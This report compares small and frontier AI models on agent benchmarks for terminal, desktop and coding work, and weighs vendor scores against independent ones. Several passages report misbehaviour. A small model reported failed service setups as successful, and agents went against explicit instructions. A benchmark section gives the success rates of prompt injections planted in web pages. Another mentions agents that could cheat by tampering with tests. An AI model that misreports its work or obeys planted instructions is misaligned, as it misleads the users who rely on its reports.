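The Terminus 2 scaffold may put small models at a disadvantage, because it requires the model to send keystrokes to a live terminal and reply in a strict format. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) compared four scaffolds on TBLite, a set of 100 mostly easier terminal tasks. GLM-5.2, an open model with 744 billion parameters, got its highest score, 84%, with Terminus 2. Tmax-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model trained for terminal work, got its lowest score, 47%, with Terminus 2 and reached 58% with a simpler scaffold. If small models larger than Tmax-9B have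 the same trouble, some of the 29-point gap comes from the scaffold.

Models below 10 billion parameters score much lower on the full benchmark. On version 2.1, with a scaffold designed for small models, Suvarna and colleagues measured 21.6% for Qwen3.5-9B and 31.5% for Tmax-9B, which is Qwen3.5-9B with further training. GLM-5.2 scored 62.3%.

### Harder versions

By mid-2026 the best models had similar scores near the top of Terminal-Bench 2.1, so the makers released Terminal-Bench 3.0, with 74 harder and more varied tasks. They also moved the tests to a separate container. When the agent finishes, the system copies its output files there for grading, so the agent has fewer ways to cheat by tampering with the tests.

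The best result at release was 34.4%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published results include no small models, but GLM-5.2 offers a rough guide. In Vals AI's tests on version 2.1, it scored 67.8%, 9 points more than Qwen3.8-27B. On version 3.0, it scored 5.1%, or about 4 of 74 tasks. If the two models rank in the same order on version 3.0, Qwen3.8-27B would solve fewer. This is only an extrapolation, and GLM-5.2 used different scaffolds in the two tests.

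In version 4.0, Terminal-Bench dropped 8 tasks, repaired 19 and gave agents eight hours per task. As of November 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* with 67.2%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. The rise from 34% to 67% reflects repaired tasks and more generous limits as well as newer models.

The longer limit should help models on slow hardware. At 40 tokens a second, a local model can generate 1.15 million tokens in eight hours. The extra time won't help much if the model chooses a wrong approach early and spends the rest of the time on it.

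Version 4.1 updated only the tests. The makers change the first number when testers must run the agents again, and the second when testers only need to regrade the old runs. Scores on 4.0 and 4.1 are therefore much more comparable than scores on 3.0 and 4.0. Qwen has since released Qwen4 35B A3B, so Qwen3.8-27B's results may already understate what the best small model can do.

### Setting up an environment

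In SWE-bench and similar benchmarks, the agent starts in a container where everything the project needs is already installed. On a fresh machine, the agent would first have to install the right versions of the dependencies, build the project and configure the services it relies on. A good score for fixing bugs is therefore weak evidence of how well a model can do this set-up work.

Set-up also depends on things outside the machine. A package that installed in March may fail to install in June because one of its dependencies has changed. Snorkel AI lists such "environment drift" among the causes of failure that Terminal-Bench's makers fixed in version 2.1. A benchmark team can repair its containers and run the test again, but an agent setting up a real server has to notice the problem and work around it.

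Suvarna and colleagues ran each task 32 times per model, and two of their examples involve configuring services. On mlflow-register, which uses MLflow, a program for tracking trained models, GLM-5.2 succeeded in 29 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in one. On token-auth-websocket, which involves a network connection that requires an access token, GLM-5.2 succeeded 26 times and Qwen3.5-9B never did, although each model had estimated its own chance of success at 88% beforehand.

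Qwen3.5-9B was just as bad at checking its work. When it read the logs of its 32 attempts at mlflow-register, it judged 31 of them successful, but at least 30 of those 31 had failed. Someone who relied on its judgement would probably end up with a broken service that the model had reported as working.

The researchers picked these extreme cases to illustrate the gap, and Qwen3.8-27B is a much stronger model. But a service can start without errors and still have the wrong port, permissions or data, so a model that checks only whether it starts will miss these faults.

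The commonest errors in terminal work generally were of this kind. Suvarna and colleagues had GPT-5 classify failed runs on TBLite. Three faults were among the most frequent for every model:

- repeating a step when nothing relevant had changed
- going against an explicit instruction
- running checks that didn't cover what the task required.

The small models made all three errors more often than GLM-5.2, but were about as likely to carry on after they should have stopped. So the large and small models failed in broadly the same ways.

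### System administration

Administrators often have to find out why something has stopped working. ITBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis adapted from an IBM benchmark, tests this on Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers across many machines. The agent gets a snapshot of an incident, with alerts, events, a map of how the components connect, and traces of requests between them. It has to name the components responsible, such as a faulty deployment or a network policy that blocks traffic.

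ITBench-AA measures only diagnosis, because the agent works from an offline snapshot. The agent can't restart a service to test a theory, and it can't make the outage worse. A model could do well on it and still be unsafe to leave in charge of a live system, where a mistaken repair might delete data or lock everyone out.

Small models seem to handle routine administration of business software best through a terminal. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B on 729 tasks across three platforms. Each model worked in three ways: by clicking through web pages, by calling ready-made tools, and by writing commands and code in a terminal. Both models had their highest success rate with the terminal on every platform.

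The models did better with the ready-made tools than with the web pages in three of the six comparisons. The researchers suggest that these tools can help smaller models because the model doesn't have to learn how the platform's programming interface works and build each request from scratch. Even so, both models did better when they built the requests themselves in a terminal.

### Running commands for a larger model

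In *Terminus-4B*, Garg, Nitin and Huang at Microsoft gave a small model a much narrower job, which was to run commands for a coding agent and return a short summary of the output. Coding agents run many builds and tests, which can produce tens of thousands of tokens. These fill up the agent's context, though it may need only one error message. The small model therefore works as a subagent, a second agent with its own context.

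The subagent uses Terminus-4B, a model trained from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and unrelated to the Terminus 2 scaffold. Its only tool is a terminal, so it has no separate tools for reading or editing files. It runs one command at a time and by default must finish within 10 turns.

In one example, the main agent had to add a feature to Serilog, a C# library. Working alone, it ran 18 terminal commands and used 2.46 million tokens. With Terminus-4B as a subagent, it asked for a build and two sets of tests. Terminus-4B ran nine commands and reported that the build had succeeded, that all 769 unit tests had passed, and that one other test had failed because a stored description of the library was out of date. The main agent used 740,000 tokens, 70% fewer than when it worked alone.

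The average reduction in the main agent's token use was smaller. Garg and colleagues report that it was up to about 30%, with no loss of performance. On SWE-bench Pro, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the main agent, token use fell by about 13% and the success rate stayed close to 30%.

That steady success rate is weaker evidence for Terminus-4B than it seems, because the rate also held up when the subagent was the original 4-billion-parameter model without the extra training. Claude Opus 4.6 could make up for poor reports by running commands itself or asking again. How often it did so is a better measure of the subagent:

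| Subagent on SWE-bench Pro | Calls after which the main agent used the terminal itself |
|---|---|
| Original 4B model | 27% |
| Terminus-4B | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet | 6% |
| Claude Opus | 4% |

Not all of these follow-up commands repeated the subagent's work, but *Terminus-4B* treats most of them as a sign that the report was not useful enough. Training halved the rate, but frontier models still did better. In a separate test on C# projects, the researchers removed the main agent's terminal so that it had to use the subagent. The main agent then called Terminus-4B again 0.89 times per task, about as often as it called Claude Opus again.

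So a very small model can learn to run commands and summarise the results nearly as well as a frontier model. These tests did not measure whether it can plan, because the main agent decided what to run, what a failure meant for the code and what to change next. The containers also came with their dependencies installed, so the subagent did not have to do the hardest part of set-up.

Models of this size do very badly when they must plan for themselves. Peng, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *LiteCoder* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored 3.5% on Terminal Bench Pro, another set of terminal tasks. Their own 4-billion-parameter model, which they trained for whole terminal tasks, scored 15.5%.

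### Which terminal work is dependable?

An average score doesn't show whether a model fails the same tasks every time or different ones, but the 32 runs per task in *Blind Spots* help to tell. Dividing the average success rate by the share of tasks that the model solved at least once gives its average success rate on the tasks within its reach:

| Model and benchmark | Average success | Solved at least once | Success on those tasks |
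|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 21.6% | 56.2% | 38% |
| Tmax-9B, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 31.5% | 61.8% | 51% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, TBLite | 42.0% | 85.0% | 49% |
| Tmax-9B, TBLite | 55.1% | 84.0% | 66% |
| GLM-5.2, TBLite | 72.8% | 92.0% | 79% |

Even on the easier benchmark, the better of the two small models failed a third of the time on tasks it could solve. A nightly job with a 66% chance of success would work seven nights in a row only about 5% of the time. Qwen3.8-27B is surely more reliable, but its score of 52 solved tasks is an average over runs, so it may solve some of them only occasionally.

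The Terminus-4B results suggest that small models are most dependable at running a build or a test suite in an environment that already works and picking out the errors. The commands are mostly standard, the job takes a few steps, and the output usually shows whether it worked. Larger small models such as Qwen3.8-27B can also complete many whole tasks, including some quite complex ones, but their work needs a reliable outside check. For the fastText task, that check could be a short script that measures the file's size and tests the model on reviews the agent never saw.

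Configuring a service from scratch is riskier, because a partial success can look like a complete one. *TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that existing terminal benchmarks often differ from developers' real workflows, so a high score may not reflect competence at routine work. Before leaving a small model to do a particular job, an owner would learn more from having it do that job 20 times in a disposable container than from any of these scores.

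## Can small models operate a browser or a desktop?

Terminals suit language models because everything in them is text. Much other software has only a graphical interface, so an agent has to look at the screen to use it. On short tasks of this kind, Qwen reports that Qwen3.8-27B has a success rate of 84.3% on OSWorld-Verified, the corrected version of OSWorld. Claude Opus 5 scores about the same, at 83.4%. But on longer desktop tasks, NVIDIA researchers measured 32% for Qwen3.8-27B and 76% for Claude Opus 5.

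### The screen loop

One OSWorld task, which Steel.dev gives as an example on its page of public results, is to enable the "Do Not Track" setting. A good run might go like this:

1. The scaffold takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the task.
2. The model decides what to do next, here to open the browser's menu.
3. It finds the menu button in the picture and replies with an action and a position, such as a left click 1,890 pixels from the left edge and 95 from the top.
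4. The scaffold moves the mouse there, clicks, waits a few seconds and takes a new screenshot.
5. The menu is now open, so the model clicks on the settings, then on the privacy page, and so on until the switch is on.
6. The model declares the task finished, and a script checks the state of the computer.

A failed terminal command usually produces an error message, but a click that misses its button often changes nothing on the screen, so the model has to detect the miss by comparing the new screenshot with the old one.

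Screenshots also fill the context quickly. *Qwen-CUA* (Shuai Bai, Tianyi Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a 397-billion-parameter model that Qwen trained for computer use, with a scaffold that keeps at most 20 screenshots. When a 21st arrives, the scaffold replaces the oldest ten with a line of placeholder text but keeps the model's reasoning and actions from those steps. Removing ten at a time leaves the earlier context unchanged for the next ten steps, so the server can reuse its KV cache. These savings would matter even more on a home computer. If a screenshot takes 2,000 tokens, 20 of them need 2.6 GB of cache in Qwen3.8-27B, and 150 would overflow its context window.

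### Finding the button and choosing the right one

Deciding to open the menu is planning. Turning "the menu button" into a position on the screen is a separate skill, which researchers call grounding. Some agents of 2025 used a different model for each, and their results show how much each skill mattered. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the benchmark's official results, has these scores from July 2025:

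| Planner | Grounding | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | o3 | 23.0% |
| o3 | Jedi-7B | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o | Jedi-7B | 29.3% |

OpenAI's o3 was one of the best reasoning models of its day, but it did poorly on its own. Its success rate more than doubled when Jedi-7B, a 7-billion-parameter grounding model, located the on-screen elements for it. The scaffold also changed, so Jedi-7B may not account for the whole gain. With GPT-4o as the planner, Jedi-7B raised the success rate to only 29.3%. In mid-2025, a small model could locate buttons for a much larger one, but good grounding couldn't make up for weaker planning.

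### Pixels, page structure and code

An agent can read the structure of a web page or program as text instead of working from pixels. A web page's DOM lists its headings, links and form fields. Operating systems keep a similar list of a program's controls, called the accessibility tree, mainly for screen readers. Both give the agent the names of buttons directly. But Bai and colleagues point out that many desktop programs, older systems and professional tools expose some of their functions only visually.

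Other agents write code or shell commands where they can and use the mouse for the rest. On the official leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 72.1% with mouse and keyboard alone, and an agent built on the same model scores 81.5% when it may also write code. AutoGLM-OS-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model from 2025, scored 48.0% with code, slightly above the 45.0% that the 72-billion-parameter OpenCUA-72B scored without code. The agents differ in other ways, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of code. They suggest, though, that a fair number of OSWorld tasks can be done more easily with code than through the screen, so a high score is not always evidence of skill with a mouse.

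Adding a shell can also lower a model's score. Bai and colleagues gave two models a Bash shell on MyPCBench, a set of tasks that involve a user's own files, accounts and history. Qwen-CUA's runs became shorter, from 63.6 turns to 49.1, but its score fell from 58.7 to 55.1. Qwen3.7 lost almost 10 points. The researchers attribute the drops to the models not having learned when to switch between the shell and the graphical interface. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B did better in a terminal than on web pages in the enterprise tests described earlier, but there each model had only one interface at a time and never had to switch.

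### From 4% to 84% in thirteen months

These are the main small models' scores on OSWorld-Verified. The official results come from runs that the benchmark's team checked. Dates are when the leaderboard entry was made for official results and when the model was released for all others.

| Model | Date | Success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | July 2025 | 3.9% | Official |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | July 2025 | 27.4% | Official |
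| OpenCUA-7B | July 2025 | 26.6% | Official |
| OpenCUA-32B | July 2025 | 34.8% | Official |
| EvoCUA-8B | January 2026 | 46.1% | Official |
| Qwen3.5-27B | February 2026 | 56.2% | Wizwand |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 32B | March 2026 | 55.4% | Official |
| Holo3-35B-A3B | April 2026 | 80.4% | Official |
| Qwen3.6-27B | April 2026 | 63.9% | Qwen |
| Qwen3.8-27B | August 2026 | 84.3% | Qwen |

(The figure for Qwen3.5-27B is from Wizwand's *Computer Use on OSWorld (Verified)*, a page that collects scores from elsewhere.)

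In mid-2025, general models of this size could hardly use a computer. Qwen2.5-VL-32B could describe a screenshot, but it completed only about one task in 25. The useful small models were built specifically for computer use. ByteDance and Tsinghua University made UI-TARS-1.5-7B, and the University of Hong Kong and Moonshot AI trained the OpenCUA models on recordings of people using computers. Microsoft's Fara-7B, from late 2025, was built for web tasks and also worked from screenshots, but it has no entry on the official OSWorld-Verified leaderboard. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% on that leaderboard in July 2025, 9 points more than OpenCUA-32B.

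By 2026 general models had learned to use a screen as the specialists do. Qwen3.8-27B also writes code and answers questions, yet it scores three times as high as the specialist UI-TARS-1.5-7B. Qwen hasn't described how it trained this model to use a screen, but its work on Qwen-CUA suggests the scale of such training. For Qwen-CUA, Bai and colleagues built about 40,000 tasks, each with a starting state and a program to check the result, and ran tens of thousands of virtual computers at once. They also recorded people working in everyday and professional software, including design programs such as Blender.

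### What a score of 84% means

By Qwen's figure, the model scores about as well as the frontier models of the same month. Claude Opus 5 joined the official leaderboard on 1 August 2026 at 83.4%, and Claude Fable 5 joined the same day at 86.0%. Qwen's table lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 72.7%. The benchmark has only 369 tasks, so the Qwen model's lead over Claude Opus 5 is about three tasks, and Holo3's official result varied by more than that between two runs.

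Qwen doesn't give the step limit or other settings for its run. The score is still plausible, because Holo3-35B-A3B, a model of similar size, had reached 80.4% in the official results four months earlier.

However, the tasks are short, and most involve a single program. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports that the median task takes a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. UI-TARS-1.5-7B gained little from a higher step limit, scoring 24.5% with a limit of 15 and 27.4% with a limit of 100. A score of 84% is also not close to a superhuman level that would make the remaining errors unimportant. Steel.dev gives a human success rate of 72%, but that figure is for the original benchmark, before XLANG Lab corrected its faulty tasks.

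### Nine subgoals in a row

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OSWorld-Pro*, provide the NVIDIA test of Qwen3.8-27B. Their 305 tasks have an average of 9.2 subgoals, each of which depends on earlier ones, and involve an average of 3.45 programs. An agent passes only if it completes every subgoal that human annotators considered possible. Here are the results, in per cent:

| Model | All tasks | Unusual programs | Four or more programs | Unfamiliar desktops |
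|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7 | 81.2 | 70.6 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8 | 76.1 | 70.6 | 78.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next (125B) | 55.1 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 32.1 | 43.6 | 33.9 | 12.7 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 10.2 | 20.5 | 6.4 | 0.0 |

The last column is the most telling. OSWorld uses one version of Linux with one desktop design. Wang and colleagues built 79 tasks on other versions, where the menus and windows look different. Claude Opus 5 solved 59 of these and Qwen3.8-27B solved 10. The tasks can't be much harder in themselves, since Claude did about as well on them as on the rest. Qwen3.8-27B's skill therefore seems to depend heavily on the kind of desktop that OSWorld and much of the public training data share. (Whether developers tune their models to OSWorld itself is part of a wider question about published scores.)

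Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the runs. It agreed with the human annotators on 94.1% of subgoals, compared with 95.6% for independent human reviewers, so grading errors can't explain a 44-point gap.

Poor clicking doesn't explain the gap either. Wang and colleagues measured how often an action aimed at a possible subgoal brought the agent closer to it. The rate was 80.0% for Qwen3.8-27B, 78.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 86.5% for Claude Opus 5. Qwen3.8-27B thus about matched GPT-5.6 Sol, which finished more than twice as many tasks, although the small model's rate may be inflated because it reached fewer of the later subgoals.

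A small difference in success rate per subgoal can produce a large difference per task. If an agent completes each of nine subgoals with probability q and gets no further after its first failure, its task success rate is q⁹. Solving for q from the measured task success rates gives 0.88 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.97 for Claude Opus 5. With these values, the two models are predicted to complete 56% and 86% of all subgoals, close to the measured 54.9% and 85.6%. The fit is worse for GPT-5.6 Sol, which completed 93% of subgoals, compared with a predicted 85%.

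### Work that takes people an hour or more

OSWorld 2.0, from June 2026, has 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files a travel expense claim. It has to read the rules in a PDF, match receipts in an inbox to charges on a bank website, and find an employee's details in an old report. A new email may arrive and change the task halfway through, and the agent can settle one inconsistency only by asking the user. Each task has about 27 checks, and the final state has to pass all of them.

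The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the tasks, at about $72 each. It earned 54.8% of the partial credit, so it typically did much of the work but left something wrong. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and none of those that take more than 163 minutes.

The published runs include no small model, but the scores of larger ones show how little OSWorld-Verified reveals about such work. All figures are in per cent:

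| Model | OSWorld-Verified | OSWorld-Pro | OSWorld 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-CUA | 86.2 | | 18.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 84.3 | 32.1 | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.5 | 77.7 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7 | | 13.0 |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2 | 28.9 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 73.3 | | 2.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1 | | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1 | | 8.3 |

MiniMax M3, which has 428 billion parameters, is the best basis for estimating how Qwen3.8-27B would do on OSWorld 2.0, because the two have similar scores on OSWorld-Pro. If they also did equally well on OSWorld 2.0, Qwen3.8-27B would complete about five of the 108 tasks. Qwen-CUA's results suggest a higher estimate, since Qwen's newer training raised scores on OSWorld 2.0 as well as OSWorld-Verified. But Qwen-CUA is almost 15 times as large as Qwen3.8-27B, whose OSWorld-Pro result suggests that its skill carries over less well to harder tasks.

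Qwen reports one result on long professional work, from Agents' Last Exam. Qwen3.8-27B has a pass@1 of 20.4%, almost twice Qwen3.6-27B's 10.6%. Only about a third of the benchmark's public tasks mainly require graphical software, so much of the improvement may be unrelated to operating a graphical interface.

### Websites and phones

Qwen reports that Qwen3.8-27B scores 64.8% on WebArena-Verified, which tests agents on tasks in working copies of everyday websites. Qwen3.6-27B scored 48.8%. Bai and colleagues report 65.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 68.9% for GPT-5.5, but on the original WebArena, where scores may run lower. Qwen3.7 scored 46.2% on the original, while Qwen reports 55.3% on the Verified version for Qwen3.7-Plus, apparently the same model. If the frontier models gained as much from the change of version, they would be about 10 to 13 points ahead of Qwen3.8-27B.

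On AndroidWorld, which uses an emulated phone, Qwen reports 81.9% for Qwen3.8-27B and 62.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. This is weak evidence that the small model is better at using phones in general. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes the benchmark's simpler, single-app tasks as saturated for specialised agents.

Agents are harder to test on live websites, which change their layout, block automated visitors and keep a history that testers can't reset. Partly for these reasons, XLANG Lab built its own copies of 31 web services for OSWorld 2.0. Qwen lists no score for Qwen3.8-27B on a live-site benchmark such as Online-Mind2Web, so its ability there is largely unknown. Bai and colleagues tried the much larger Qwen-CUA on the real web as a Chrome extension. In one demonstration, it bought and set up a virtual machine from a cloud provider, asking the user to confirm the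 important steps. The trial also exposed problems that benchmarks had missed, including trouble with unfamiliar layouts and with recovering from failed actions, but the researchers give no success rate.

### Failures peculiar to the screen

Some agents still click on the wrong thing. Only 39% of MiniMax M3's clicks on OSWorld-Pro brought it closer to its subgoal, and it often missed simple targets such as a window's close button. Qwen3.8-27B did much better, at 82.7%, compared with 89.0% for Claude Opus 5. Qwen had more trouble with dragging, which matters for tasks such as resizing an object or selecting part of an image. Its rate for drags was 51.6%, compared with 73.9% for Claude.

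The screen can also change while the model is thinking. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, a pop-up advertisement drifts across a booking site. The agent clicks where it saw the close button, but the button has since moved. The screen changes continuously like this in six of the 108 tasks. A small model on a home computer would be especially prone to such errors if it runs slowly. Qwen3.8-27B produced about 310 tokens per step on OSWorld-Pro, which would take roughly 10 seconds at 30 tokens a second.

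Qwen3.8-27B probably often fails by stopping early. Its runs on OSWorld-Pro averaged 48.5 steps, and the step limit can't explain this because MiniMax M3 averaged 201. Qwen3.8-27B spent an average of 6.3 steps on each subgoal it completed and 12.3 on each feasible subgoal it failed. At those rates, a typical run would complete about five subgoals, spend a dozen steps on another and end early. The averages are consistent both with giving up and with wrongly treating the task as finished.

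Subgoals that can't be completed, such as choosing a menu option that doesn't exist, have the opposite effect. Qwen3.8-27B averaged 32.7 steps on each, while Claude Opus 5 averaged 9.5. Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 39.8.

Web pages can also contain text that someone has planted to hijack the agent, such as an instruction in a forum post. On RedTeamCUA, a benchmark of such attacks, Bai and colleagues found that the attacks succeeded in 36.6% of cases against Qwen3.7, 16.4% against Qwen-CUA and 0.7% against Claude Opus 4.8. None of these models is small, but the two Qwen results suggest that it is risky to let a local Qwen model use a browser with saved passwords.

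Benchmarks mostly avoid log-in walls. Testers can leave out eight Google Drive tasks in OSWorld-Verified because they need manual configuration, and XLANG Lab's copies of websites don't block automated visitors. A real site may require a password, a code from the owner's phone or proof that the visitor is human. An agent working alone may have no legitimate way to provide the code or the proof, even if it operates a browser well.

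## How far can the published scores of small models be trusted?

The scores that developers publish for their small models show what those models can do in good conditions. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's scores for its last two 27-billion-parameter models are more than 14 points higher than Vals AI's. Frontier models tested with the same scaffold usually score within 3 points of their official results. But small models can still do well in independent tests. On SWE-bench Verified, Vals AI scores Qwen3.8-27B almost 8 points above Claude Opus 4.6.

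### Same name, different test

Two scores on the same benchmark can differ for at least seven reasons:

- The scaffold may differ. On the official Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's own Codex CLI and 78.2% in Terminus 2. AgentScope, a maker of agent software, ran 150 tasks in three scaffolds. Claude Opus 4.6 varied by 2.3 points, Qwen3.6-27B by 3.8 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 11.5.
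- So may the reasoning effort. Qubrid AI's *Qwen3.8-27B Benchmarks* (2026) lists Artificial Analysis' August scores for the model as 52 at the highest effort, 44 at medium and 35 with reasoning off.
- Testers set different limits on time, steps and tokens. SWE-rebench (2026), a leaderboard built from recent GitHub problems, used to stop agents after 80 steps. GPT-5 at high effort scored 36.3% with that limit and 38.3% with 160 steps.
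- Some testers leave out or edit tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, GPT-5's score came from 477 of the 500 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 489. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks would drop to 71.6% if it failed the other 23.
- The number of attempts matters, as does the way of counting them. On SWE-rebench, Devstral Small 2 solves 38.9% of tasks per attempt but 63.2% at least once in five attempts. For Claude Opus 4.6 the figures are 65.3% and 70.2%. The gap between the two models is 26 points by the first count and 7 by the second.
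- The weights may have different precision. Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-FP8* describes the results of an 8-bit version as "nearly identical" to the original's, but gives no numbers.
- Finally, it matters who runs the test. A maker knows which settings suit its model and can try several before publishing. An outside tester usually treats all models alike.

### The footnotes on Qwen's model card

Qwen's model card compares Qwen3.8-27B with Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort. These are the five text-based agentic tests for which it has both scores:

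| Test | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 73.0 | 78.2 | Outside test |
| NL2Repo-Bench | 42.3 | 47.6 | Outside test |
| SWE-bench Pro | 61.7 | 53.4 | Outside test, edited for Qwen only |
| CoWorkBench | 70.7 | 68.2 | Qwen's own |
| QwenSWEBench | 79.0 | 63.8 | Qwen's own |

The SWE-bench Pro row compares scores obtained under different conditions. Qwen ran its own model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold, after correcting tasks it considered faulty. For Claude Opus 4.6, it copied the officially reported score, which doesn't reflect those corrections. Qwen reran the other models in the table on the corrected tasks, so its comparison with Qwen3.6-27B (53.5) and Muse Glimmer (51.2) is much sounder.

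QwenSWEBench, CoWorkBench and RecreationBench, in which agents rebuild applications, are in-house tests, so outsiders can't check the tasks or repeat the runs. Even if Qwen never trained on these tasks, a company that tracks a test throughout development tends to keep the training methods that raise its score on it. Qwen3.8-27B scored almost 30 points higher than its predecessor on QwenSWEBench, compared with 8 points higher on SWE-bench Pro.

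One user complained on the model's Qwen discussion page that it beats Claude Opus 4.6 only on Alibaba's own tests. That is nearly true of these five tests, where the only exception is the mismatched row. It is wrong for the card as a whole, because Qwen3.8-27B also leads on two tests that Alibaba did not make, OSWorld-Verified and the competitive programming test LiveCodeBench.

Some of the footnotes describe choices that made the tests harder for Qwen's model or easier for its rivals. On NL2Repo-Bench, where a model writes a whole project from a description, Qwen blocked commands that could have downloaded the finished project. On a visual mathematics test, Qwen used one fixed prompt for Qwen3.8-27B and the better of two prompts for every other model.

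### Makers' scores and independent scores

Vals AI ran several of the same models on Terminal-Bench with the Terminus 2 scaffold. The version 2.0 results are from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026). All scores are in per cent:

| Model | Version | Published score | Vals AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.1 | 73.0 (Qwen) | 58.4 | −14.6 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.0 | 59.3 (Qwen) | 44.9 | −14.4 |
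| Qwen3.7-Plus | 2.1 | 64.0 (Qwen) | 52.8 | −11.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2.0 | 42.9 (Qwen) | 39.3 | −3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.0 | 59.3 (Qwen) | 58.4 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1 | 78.2 (Terminal-Bench) | 76.4 | −1.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.1 | 80.4 (Terminal-Bench) | 80.5 | +0.1 |

(Claude Opus 4.5's score is for a run without extended reasoning. With it, the model scored 53.9.)

The differences between published scores and Vals AI's seem to depend more on who made the model than on its size. Qwen's published figures are close to Vals AI's for other companies' models but much higher for its own. The two largest differences are for small models, but Gemma 4 31B is also small and scored less than 4 points lower in Vals AI's tests than in the published results. Qwen3.7-Plus, a hosted model whose weights Alibaba hasn't released, scored 11 points lower.

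The scaffold probably doesn't explain Qwen3.8-27B's shortfall, because Qwen's card also lists Terminus for this test. Time limits are a more likely explanation. Qwen3.6-27B took over 33 minutes per task in Vals AI's run, the longest of all 67 entries, and it could have completed more tasks with a longer limit or a faster server. But Qwen3.7-Plus took only 11 minutes, about as long as Claude Opus 4.5, so speed doesn't easily explain its shortfall. The cause remains unclear because Qwen's card gives no time limit, number of runs or other details for its Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores.

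Qwen3.6-27B tied with Claude Opus 4.5 by Qwen's figures, but by Vals AI's it was 13.5 points behind Opus 4.5 and tied with GPT-5.1. Both frontier models date from November 2025, so the small model's lag is about five months by either set of figures.

Two careful independent testers got similar scores for the best models on SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 the SWE-bench team ran current models with the same minimal scaffold and instructions. Willison (2026) points out in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* that this makes the comparison fair but leaves out any benefit a model would get from a scaffold designed for it. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) uses the same kind of scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line. For the ten best models in the SWE-bench team's run, the two sets of scores differ by 2 points on average and by at most 3.4.

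None of those ten is a small model, but their scores are useful for comparison. Published scores collected by Steel.dev, mostly from the models' makers, are higher than Vals AI's by 2 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4 for GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.6, 5 for Qwen3.6 Plus and 6 for MiniMax M2.5. A gap of a few points is therefore normal for large models too, but a gap of 14 points is not.

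Vals AI's results for Qwen3.8-27B on this benchmark are much better. The model solved 86.0% of the tasks, compared with 70.0% for Qwen3.6-27B, 78.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 97.0% for Claude Opus 5. Qwen claims to have overtaken Claude Opus 4.6 on bug-fixing, and these results support that claim better than Qwen's own SWE-bench Pro comparison does, because Vals AI tested both models with the same scaffold.

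Qwen3.8-27B's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the harder tasks. Both models solved 90% of the tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. On the 42 tasks that would take one to four hours, Qwen3.8-27B solved 69% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 43%. The small model may plan better, or it may have remembered solutions, which would produce the same pattern because memory helps most on tasks that a model would otherwise fail.

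### Contamination

The bug reports, fixes and tests behind SWE-bench Verified have been on the web for years, and a model trained on a fix may reproduce it without working out what was wrong. By Willison's count, 231 of the benchmark's 500 tasks also come from a single project, the web framework Django, so extra training on Django code could raise a model's score without making it much better at anything else.

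In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and reported that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems. Contamination therefore affects large models as well as small ones. Large models can memorize more of their training data, so accidental exposure probably raises their scores more. Deliberate tuning to a well-known test may matter more for small models.

One remedy is to keep collecting new problems. *SWE-rebench* (2025) introduced an automated pipeline for this, which had already gathered more than 21,000 Python tasks. The SWE-rebench leaderboard's results for February 2026 use 57 problems from 46 projects, with up to 128,000 tokens of context. The table compares these results with published scores on SWE-bench Verified. The published scores for the three small models come from Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-bench Verified (generic score)*, which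 doesn't identify the testers, and those for the larger models come from Steel.dev.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-rebench | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72.4 | 58.9 | −13.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.2 | 34.0 | −25.2 |
| Devstral Small 2 | 68.0 | 38.9 | −29.1 |
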